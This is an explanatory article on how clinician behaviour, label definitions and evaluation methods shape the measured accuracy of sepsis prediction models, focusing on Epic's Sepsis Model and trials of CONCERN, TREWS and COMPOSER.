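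Many sepsis models aim to predict onset within the next six hours. A model that did this perfectly would first alert about an hour after the average respondent had started treatment. Seven hours before onset, the label is still "no sepsis", so predicting a high probability counts as a large error. Training therefore pushes the score down when these clinicians would have wanted to act.

The survey used only eight cases, all of patients who turned out to have sepsis, so it can't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. Clinicians also concentrate more when reading a vignette for a study than during a night shift with twenty patients. On real wards, and using a different definition of sepsis, Kamran and colleagues found a median gap of under an hour between the antibiotic order and the criteria being met. Seven hours is probably too large an estimate of how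 long before the label clinicians typically act, but it seems much more certain that they do act before it.

Weissman and colleagues conclude that developers should predict outcomes that match bedside decisions. One such outcome would be a label based on when a panel of clinicians would have treated the patient. This label would no longer depend on whether the patient's own doctor noticed the condition, but it would still depend on clinical judgement, and the panel could only use the results of tests that somebody had ordered.

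### Onset depends on when someone tests

Organ failure begins before the laboratory reports it. If a patient's creatinine rises overnight and nobody takes blood until 7 am, the recorded onset is in the morning.

Lam and colleagues looked for this effect in 5,985 patients who met the Medicare criteria at two San Diego hospitals. In 48.7% of emergency department cases, organ failure first appeared in the record after clinicians had suspected sepsis, by a median of 1.7 hours. The figure was 30.8% on the wards and 14.4% in intensive care, where staff test more often. Emergency patients whose organ failure appeared late were missing an average of 4.2 of the five relevant laboratory results in the six hours before suspicion, compared with 2.8 for the other emergency patients.

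Several of the researchers founded or work for a company that sells sepsis software, and they argue that earlier testing could reveal organ failure sooner. But some of these patients may have had healthy organs at first, and many would have arrived less than six hours earlier. Neither the study nor a model trained on the same timestamps can distinguish organ failure that began late from organ failure that was detected late because testing was delayed.

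The way researchers handle missing tests can change the number of sepsis cases several times over. Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), in *MGP-AttTCN*, labelled the same database of Boston intensive-care patients in two ways. An earlier group had left the SOFA score blank if any part of it was missing, which gave 1,797 cases. Rosnati and Fortuin counted the missing parts as normal and found 7,936. Under the earlier rule, a patient with liver failure and few other measurements counted as septic only after a general collapse had prompted a full set of tests. That rule selected sicker patients and dated their sepsis later, which made the cases easier for the models to predict.

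Rosnati and Fortuin suggest that the extra patients are those whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis and so had not measured everything. That may be true of some, but they all had a culture and an antibiotic, so somebody suspected an infection at some point. Both sets leave out patients whom nobody ever suspected of having an infection.

### Some labels are easier to predict

Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis can still date its onset differently. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods*, dated it by organ failure, by the first suspicion of infection, or by whichever came earlier. All three kinds of model they trained were best at predicting the first suspicion of infection.

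| Model | AUROC, organ failure | AUROC, suspicion | AUROC, whichever came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The weakest model predicted suspicion better than the strongest predicted organ failure, so someone comparing two papers by AUROC alone could easily pick the wrong model.

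The models predicted suspicion better than organ failure, but much of the difference came from the choice of patients. The researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so each definition of onset excluded different people. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every definition, the difference shrank from 0.051 to 0.009 for the neural network and roughly halved, from 0.037 to 0.019, for the decision trees.

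In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same patients against three definitions of sepsis. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which they had trained locally on Sepsis-3, on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in a Massachusetts-based system, without showing staff the scores. Under a version of SEP-1 adapted for computers, 1.2% of visits counted as sepsis, the median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours, and the model's AUROC was 0.94. The corresponding figures were 2.9%, 4.1 hours and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 2.0%, 1.7 hours and 0.85 under the CDC definition.

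The model therefore ranked patients best on SEP-1, a label it had not been trained to predict. One likely reason is that patients who met SEP-1 were sicker (21.9% died in hospital) and their onset was dated later, which left more time for abnormal results to accumulate. Positive predictive value, however, was highest for Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because more patients met that definition.

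The meta-analysis *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (2026) found that models had higher average discrimination with billing-code labels and tended to have lower discrimination with Sepsis-3. Codes probably make the task easier because they mark the obvious cases, so a model that predicts them well may have learned to find the patients least likely to be overlooked. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance caused by inaccurate coding in administrative health data* (2023) found that 41.9% of patients in the German charts with a code for severe sepsis died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients whom reviewers judged to have it.

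The meaning of a code can also change over time. Sepsis cases in US billing data rose by 10.3% a year from 2009 to 2014, while Rhee and colleagues found almost no change using their clinical rule. The CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* (2018) attributes the rise in coding to growing awareness of sepsis and higher payments for patients with the code. More testing can similarly raise the number of cases that meet a clinical rule, so Rhee and colleagues left lactate, which hospitals were measuring more every year, out of their main analysis of trends.

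### Asthma and pneumonia

Even when the label is death, which doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion, the outcome depends on the care the patient receives. The record contains only the outcome under that care.

The best-known example is a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another model, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

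In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them and usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The project's researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned this pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later used the data to train a more transparent model, which showed the contribution of each input as a graph. This model also learned the asthma pattern, but people could see it in the graph and correct it.

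The arithmetic is simple. For a given kind of patient, the recorded risk is an average over the treatments that such patients receive:

P(death | patient) = Σ P(treatment | patient) × P(death | patient, treatment)

The first factor on the right is the treatment policy, the rule or habit that determines who gets which care. Suppose that 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward and 5% in intensive care, and that doctors send 90% of them to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If pneumonia patients without asthma all stay on the ward and 10% of them die, asthma appears to protect patients, even though it raises the risk of death on the ward by half, from 10% to 15%.

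A model that predicts a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma is perfectly calibrated as long as the treatment policy stays the same, so it would predict the number of deaths next year well. Using it to decide who can go home is dangerous, because sending these patients home removes the treatment that made their risk low. Training on more patients from the same hospitals would not fix this, since they too would have received the usual care.

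The explanation is based on the doctors' knowledge of their own practice, not on an experiment. Another possible reason for the low death rate is that people with asthma seek help sooner when their breathing worsens. In either case, a low recorded risk is not a reason to withhold care.

Treatment can also hide sepsis cases from the training labels. If a doctor suspects an infection early and the antibiotics work, the patient's organs may never fail, so she isn't counted as a case. The model is then trained on her record from the hours before treatment as if she had never been in danger. The better a hospital is at catching a particular kind of sepsis, the lower the risk that a model trained there assigns to those patients. This bias arises before any model is in use. Methods that estimate risk under a specified treatment try to correct it, but they need assumptions about why each patient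 received the care they did.

### Cost as a label for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a related error in a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the model was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year. That cost depends on how sick a patient is and on whether they get treated. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, in part because they had less access to care, so the model gave them lower scores.

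The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a check against its own label would have found little wrong. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

The researchers then trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is a much better measure of need than cost, although a condition also has to be diagnosed before it enters the record.

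## What happened when the Epic Sepsis Model was tested before doctors had acted?

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a clinical risk model whose accuracy fell sharply when researchers counted only the scores it gave before doctors had acted. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of hospital record software, released version 1 in 2018 and a redesigned version 2 in 2022. In a test at the University of Michigan's hospital, version 1's scores from before the first sign of treatment ranked patients no better than chance. Version 2 has done much better in similar tests, but those tests also differed in their patients, label and scoring method.

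### How Epic built and scored version 1

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which means that training penalises large weights to keep chance patterns in the data from having too much influence. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model* that the company studied hundreds of possible inputs and kept 50. They included laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders, including those for antibiotics.

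The label also came from clinicians' behaviour. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Andrew Wong, a Michigan researcher who tested the model, told MedCity News (2021) that it was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". His colleague Karandeep Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that such a model learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them, although clinicians miss some cases.

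Epic told its customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. That range came from three sites, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* notes that Epic gave no single central estimate. Scoring only the predictions made before a clinician intervenes is a less strict test than it may sound, because doctors investigating a possible infection usually place several orders over time, and the early orders can help a model predict the one that counts as the onset.

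### The 2021 test in Michigan

In June 2021, Wong, Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of version 1 of the model. They used 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis, which they defined using clinical criteria as well as codes. They found an AUROC of 0.63 when they counted only the scores from before the onset of sepsis.

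With the alert threshold at six, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that if clinicians re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded six, they would have to do so 109 times to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

The study also recorded which patients received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, about 60% had received them and roughly 680 had not. The model therefore flagged about 39% of the patients who received timely antibiotics, but only about 21% of those who did not, for whom a warning would have been most useful. This pattern could arise if the score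 partly tracked doctors' suspicion, or if the patients treated late had milder or less typical symptoms, which any model would find harder to recognise.

Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. In correspondence quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, it also objected that they had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because Epic itself recommended one between five and eight, and the threshold does not affect AUROC. Simply rescaling the scores would not have changed AUROC either, though refitting the model's weights to local data might have.

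The objection about definitions is stronger. Epic trained version 1 to predict billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the model reached an AUROC of 0.83 against diagnosis codes, the top of Epic's range. The model may well have been as good as Epic said at predicting the label Epic had chosen. But the Michigan label is more relevant to a hospital that wants to find patients with sepsis.

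A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and that in live use it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or about 38 stays for each patient.

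Michigan was not an unusually bad site. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 encounters, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once, where a feverish, confused patient stands out less because many others are just as ill.

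### Stopping the clock at the first order

The 2021 study counted every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, including scores from hours when a doctor might already have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, tested how version 1 performed before those orders. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

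| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before doctors had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the model flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of its alerts were for patients who never did.

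The first row doesn't usefully measure early warning, because the model gets credit for scores that rose after the patient already had sepsis. But it explains how hospitals could reach opposite opinions of the same product. Kamran and colleagues note that some earlier evaluations with strong results had used scores from the whole stay. They also link their last row to the 2021 study's finding that the score often crossed the alert threshold only after a patient had received antibiotics or had lactate measured.

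They repeated the test with one or two types of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture order. Using only scores from before either diagnostic order (culture or lactate) gave 0.49, and using only those from before either treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) gave 0.55. The small effect of fluids means little, since fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis had an order for them, and that order typically came around the time the criteria were met. Blood cultures are more informative, because excluding the scores that followed a culture order removed most of the model's discrimination.

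Many readers saw these results misreported. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), the press release for the study, described the AUROC for predictions made before a blood culture as the model giving higher risk scores to only 53% of patients who got sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* repeated the figures as the share of high-risk patients whom the model correctly identified. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 as meaning that the model "correctly identifies sepsis 63% of the time". These reports confused AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, with sensitivity, which was 33% in the 2021 study and 20% in the strictest test by Kamran and colleagues, and so made the model's poor performance look better than it was.

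Epic did not dispute the numbers in its reply to Becker's. It pointed to studies from other hospitals that had reported lower mortality and faster antibiotics after staff began using the alerts. Those studies measured how the alerts affected care, which is separate from whether the alerts came before doctors suspected sepsis.

### How much of the fall was due to suspicion?

Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, said in the press release that some of the data the model used probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 fits that explanation but does not prove it, because counting only predictions made before the first order excludes more than the order itself. It also excludes the test results that follow and the hours in which the illness becomes more obvious. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the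 time of the first order and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked whether a shortage of data explained the difference by sorting the septic patients into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. A shortage of data was therefore probably one cause, but not the only one.

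The timing of the orders also suggests that the lost hours only partly explain the drop in AUROC. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than eleven hours before the patient met the criteria, compared with about five hours for blood cultures. Stopping at the antibiotic order therefore removed more time for many patients, but lowered the AUROC less. This supports the view that the culture order, or something that accompanied it, also contributed meaningfully to the model's accuracy. The comparison is rough because some of the early antibiotics were probably ordered for other reasons, such as preventing infection after surgery.

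The best evidence comes from a second model, which the researchers built for comparison. It was also a penalised logistic regression, but it used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and information from past visits, with no orders from the current stay.

| Scores counted | Epic, version 1 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Until the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |
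| Fall in AUROC | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The performance of a model that did not use orders as inputs fell by 0.09 when the evaluation cutoff was moved earlier. If Epic's model would have lost the same amount for the same reasons, the remaining 0.06, about two-fifths of its fall, would be due to the inputs that only Epic's model had.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Epic's extra inputs included laboratory results, which reflect the patient's condition as well as the doctor's concern, so some of the 0.06 comes from losing physiological information. The comparison model may also have captured some suspicion through how often nurses took measurements. Yang and colleagues warn that ending the evaluation at a proxy for recognition changes which patients and scores are compared, so the fall cannot directly measure the contribution of clinical judgement. Suspicion probably explains a substantial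 part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, but quite possibly less than half.

How the study treated patients without sepsis also matters. These patients never meet the sepsis criteria, so there is no natural point at which to stop counting their scores, and many of them have blood tests and antibiotics too. Kamran and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they excluded these patients' scores after such orders, but their results suggest that they did not. The percentages in the first table imply about 15,600, 16,500 and 14,300 false alarms among the 73,816 stays without sepsis, and rounding alone could explain the differences. If the researchers had excluded those later scores, false alarms should have fallen along with correct ones.

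Patients without sepsis then had many more chances to reach a high maximum score. Half of them stayed for more than 86 hours, which at three scores an hour gives about 258 chances. Half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, which gives them at most 15 chances, and fewer before the first order. If the scores were random and independent, a patient with 15 scores would have a higher maximum than one with 258 in only 15 of 273 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the true effect is far smaller, but it still lowers the AUROC. This may be why version 1 scored 0.47, slightly but clearly below chance, and why a model based on vital signs scored only 0.51.

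The same effect inflates the model's measured performance when scores are counted until discharge. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, three times as long as the others, so they had more chances of a high score. Part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 therefore comes from comparing patients' highest scores over unequal periods. This does not change the practical finding that, at the threshold the hospital used, version 1 caught few cases of sepsis before doctors had begun to act and raised about nineteen false alarms for each one it caught.

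### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic told Becker's that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). STAT used internal company documents to describe the main changes in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it. It had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

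| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Penalised logistic regression with fixed weights | Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it |
| Training data | Three health systems | Three health systems, then usually the hospital's own records |
| Label | Billing codes | Sepsis-3 |
| Onset | A clinician's intervention | The time the patient meets Sepsis-3 |
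| Signs of care among the inputs | Medication orders, including antibiotics | Medicines given, procedures, diagnoses and others |

Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among version 2's inputs, so Epic did not remove every input that reflects the care a patient is receiving. Version 2 may have learned less from any single order, but its training cases, defined by Sepsis-3, were still patients whom someone had suspected of having an infection.

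### Version 2 before the first order

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. Patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria in 3.3% of encounters. The researchers first measured accuracy using predictions made before that point. They then measured it again using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that order came earlier.

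| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC until Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC until the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the first order, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

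The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in the earlier study. The warning times cover only patients the model correctly flagged, but their scores typically crossed the threshold more than an hour before any order. This is much better evidence of early warning than anyone had produced for version 1.

Some of the improvement clearly came from the model. The hospitals kept version 1 running silently on the same patients, and its AUROC before Sepsis-3 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, both before Sepsis-3 and before the first order. The comparison was not quite even, though this hardly matters to a hospital choosing between the two products. Version 2 had been tuned to each hospital and trained on the label used in the test, and version 1 had neither advantage.

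But version 1 also scored up to 0.84 on a test where it had earlier scored 0.62, so the test had become easier at some hospitals. The rest of the improvement comes from differences in patients, onset times and exclusions.

### Why the newer tests were easier

Kamran and colleagues studied patients admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included people whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Including such patients raises the AUROC, because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. In the nine-hospital study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits ended with the patient leaving the emergency department without being admitted. Version 2's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the model separates patients who are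 all fairly ill.

Short visits also reverse the imbalance in the number of scores. At Emory and MetroHealth, the two sites with the highest AUROCs, half the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. Wong and colleagues suggest that the AUROCs were higher because more cases at these sites began in the emergency department, and sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to detect than sepsis that develops on a ward. Both explanations probably contribute, but four sites are too few to separate them.

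Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much the evaluation method can change the results. They ran version 2 of the model silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. They first used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then went through the visits hour by hour, took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

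Other studies that scored individual predictions found higher values. Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. The method of comparison probably matters too, because these studies pooled scores from every hour of a visit, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour and then averaged the results. Most sepsis in their data began within twelve hours of arrival, and high scores were also most common at the start. A model can therefore get a higher value in a pooled comparison by giving new arrivals higher scores, even if those scores don't separate the new arrivals who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

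The small drop in AUROC when only scores from before the first order are counted also depends on how researchers date the onset of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found no fall in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 by the culture or antibiotic, so the stricter cut-off removed almost no scores. For SEP-1, whose onset they dated by vital signs and organ failure, the AUROC fell slightly.

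Sepsis-3 does not use lactate orders to date the onset of sepsis, and counting only predictions made before a lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition under any definition. The 0.75 should be read with caution because another measure, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. That measure tends to rise when a larger share of patients have the disease, so the lactate cut-off probably left a sicker and more uniform group. The lower AUROC could reflect dependence on the lactate order or a group of patients who were harder to rank.

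In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median warning time at three of the four sites shrank by an hour or less when it was measured to the first order instead of to Sepsis-3, so the two cut-offs were close together for a typical flagged patient. At the fourth site, Oregon, the median fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and AUROC dropped the most. The drop in AUROC may therefore be larger when doctors act long before the Sepsis-3 label, but a difference of 0.01 between sites is weak evidence for this.

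Version 2's alerts were also live during that study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could make the patient count as a Sepsis-3 case that the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They note that the rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but alerts could still have changed the timing of orders without changing the rate of sepsis. The silent tests in the Boston area avoid this problem.

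Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition in that hour without a blood count result. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. These patients became septic, or already were, before the model could give a reliable warning, so any measure of how many cases it finds in practice should count them as misses.

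Even with these advantages, most of version 2's alerts are false. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, it raises about three false alarms for each correct alert in Oregon and nearly seven at Michigan. Staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next twelve hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, but Tuttle and colleagues found that muting the model for eight hours after each alert lowered its hour-by-hour AUROC to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silences a later warning for the same patient, closer to when sepsis begins.

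The same threshold performs differently at different hospitals. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected or give its staff far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

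## Do models that draw on clinicians' behaviour still help patients?

A model whose predictions reflect what clinicians already suspect can still help a patient if the suspicion has not yet led to the right care. A nurse may be worried about someone whom no doctor has seen for hours. A doctor may suspect infection in six patients but have time to examine only two, or may order cultures and then be called away before starting antibiotics. In each case, someone already has the important information, and an alert helps by getting it to the right person or prompting the next step.

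Two large randomised trials of alerts from such models found fewer deaths. Most other studies compare groups of patients who may have differed before any alert appeared.

### Passing on a nurse's concern

Nurses write their worries into the record, for example as comments beside vital signs, but other staff rarely read them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. With a paper chart, a nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a value in red, but electronic records offer few equally visible ways to flag a concern. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) adds that nurses find it hard to justify a concern based on subtle changes when the vital signs look normal and the warning score is still below its threshold.

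Nurses check on a patient more often when they are worried. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues built the CONCERN early warning system to make that worry visible. It uses how often and when nurses assess a patient to produce an hourly risk score for the whole care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The model was thus designed to learn from the care-process signals that can mislead a sepsis model.

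A cluster-randomised trial tested CONCERN by randomly assigning whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use it or not. The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

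This is the best evidence that a model can help patients by drawing on clinicians' behaviour, but the true effect is probably smaller than the 42% relative reduction in deaths. That is a very large reduction for a system that only prompts staff to look again, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that earlier systems based on physiology had mixed results. The number of units also matters more than the number of patients. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 37 units, averaging between four and eight deaths per unit, so a few units with unusually frail patients could noticeably shift the comparison.

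The effect on intensive care is harder to interpret, because an unplanned transfer can mean that staff noticed a decline too late or that they noticed it in time to save the patient. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. But in an appraisal for other physicians, Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system, which implies more transfers. If CONCERN works partly by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital with no free intensive-care beds would benefit less.

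CONCERN also shows that clinicians can recognise the same problem at different times. Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for tests or treatment, but a nurse may have been worried for hours by then. A score based on that worry can be accurate before the first order and give the doctor information that the nurse already had.

### Choosing among patients already under suspicion

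A score can help staff in a busy emergency department decide which patients with a suspected infection to see first. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran version 1 of Epic's sepsis model silently for nine months before it began using the model, according to the Ohio Hospital Association's *November Sepsis Presentation* (2021). Among patients with a suspected infection, a score of five or more identified 89.5% of those who died or had a three-day stay in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4%. Of the patients it flagged, 27% had one of these outcomes, compared with 2% of the others.

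These figures imply that about 12 in every 100 such patients had a bad outcome. The score would flag about 38 of the 100, including roughly ten of the 12, whereas 38 patients chosen at random would include four or five. A culture order could not distinguish the patients who had bad outcomes from the rest, because every patient in the group had one.

However, doctors can see who looks ill, so they don't choose at random, and the test did not compare the score with their own ranking. The alert also came before antibiotics only 53.6% of the time, so in many cases staff would have decided to treat the patient before seeing the alert.

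### TREWS and the patients whose alerts staff confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, learns partly from how clinicians behave, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Staff who receive an alert can open a page and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. They did so for 89% of 31,591 alerts at five hospitals and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Few other sepsis alerts have had such a high response rate.

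The main study of TREWS followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14% and 18%.

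All of these patients had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. It compares fast and slow responses, and a clinician who confirms an alert quickly has probably recognised the sepsis. Sepsis is easier to recognise in patients with typical symptoms, who may also be more likely to survive. In the hypothetical example below, neither the alert nor its confirmation affects survival.

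| | Patients with an alert | Confirmed within three hours | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 600 | 480 | 12% |
| Unclear symptoms | 400 | 160 | 20% |

About 90 of the 640 patients with a confirmed alert die (14.0%), compared with 62 of the other 360 (17.3%). The 3.3-point difference is the same as in the study, even though the alert had no effect.

Statistical adjustment can account for differences that appear in the record, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't record. The bias could instead make fast responses look less helpful than they are, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The result is therefore better evidence for acting quickly on suspected sepsis than for TREWS itself. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the study as a "prospective multisite trial",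 but it was not randomised.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's record differs too much from those it was trained on, for example because too many test results are missing. This gives some protection against the awareness deadlock, in which a lack of tests produces a reassuringly low score.

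Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, compared the timing of COMPOSER's alarms with that of Epic's model in one emergency department. COMPOSER's alarm came a median of 2.1 hours before the antibiotic order and 0.8 hours before the culture order. The figures for Epic's model were 0.6 and 0.2 hours. COMPOSER's developers ran this comparison, but it suggests that their model typically gave staff at least some warning.

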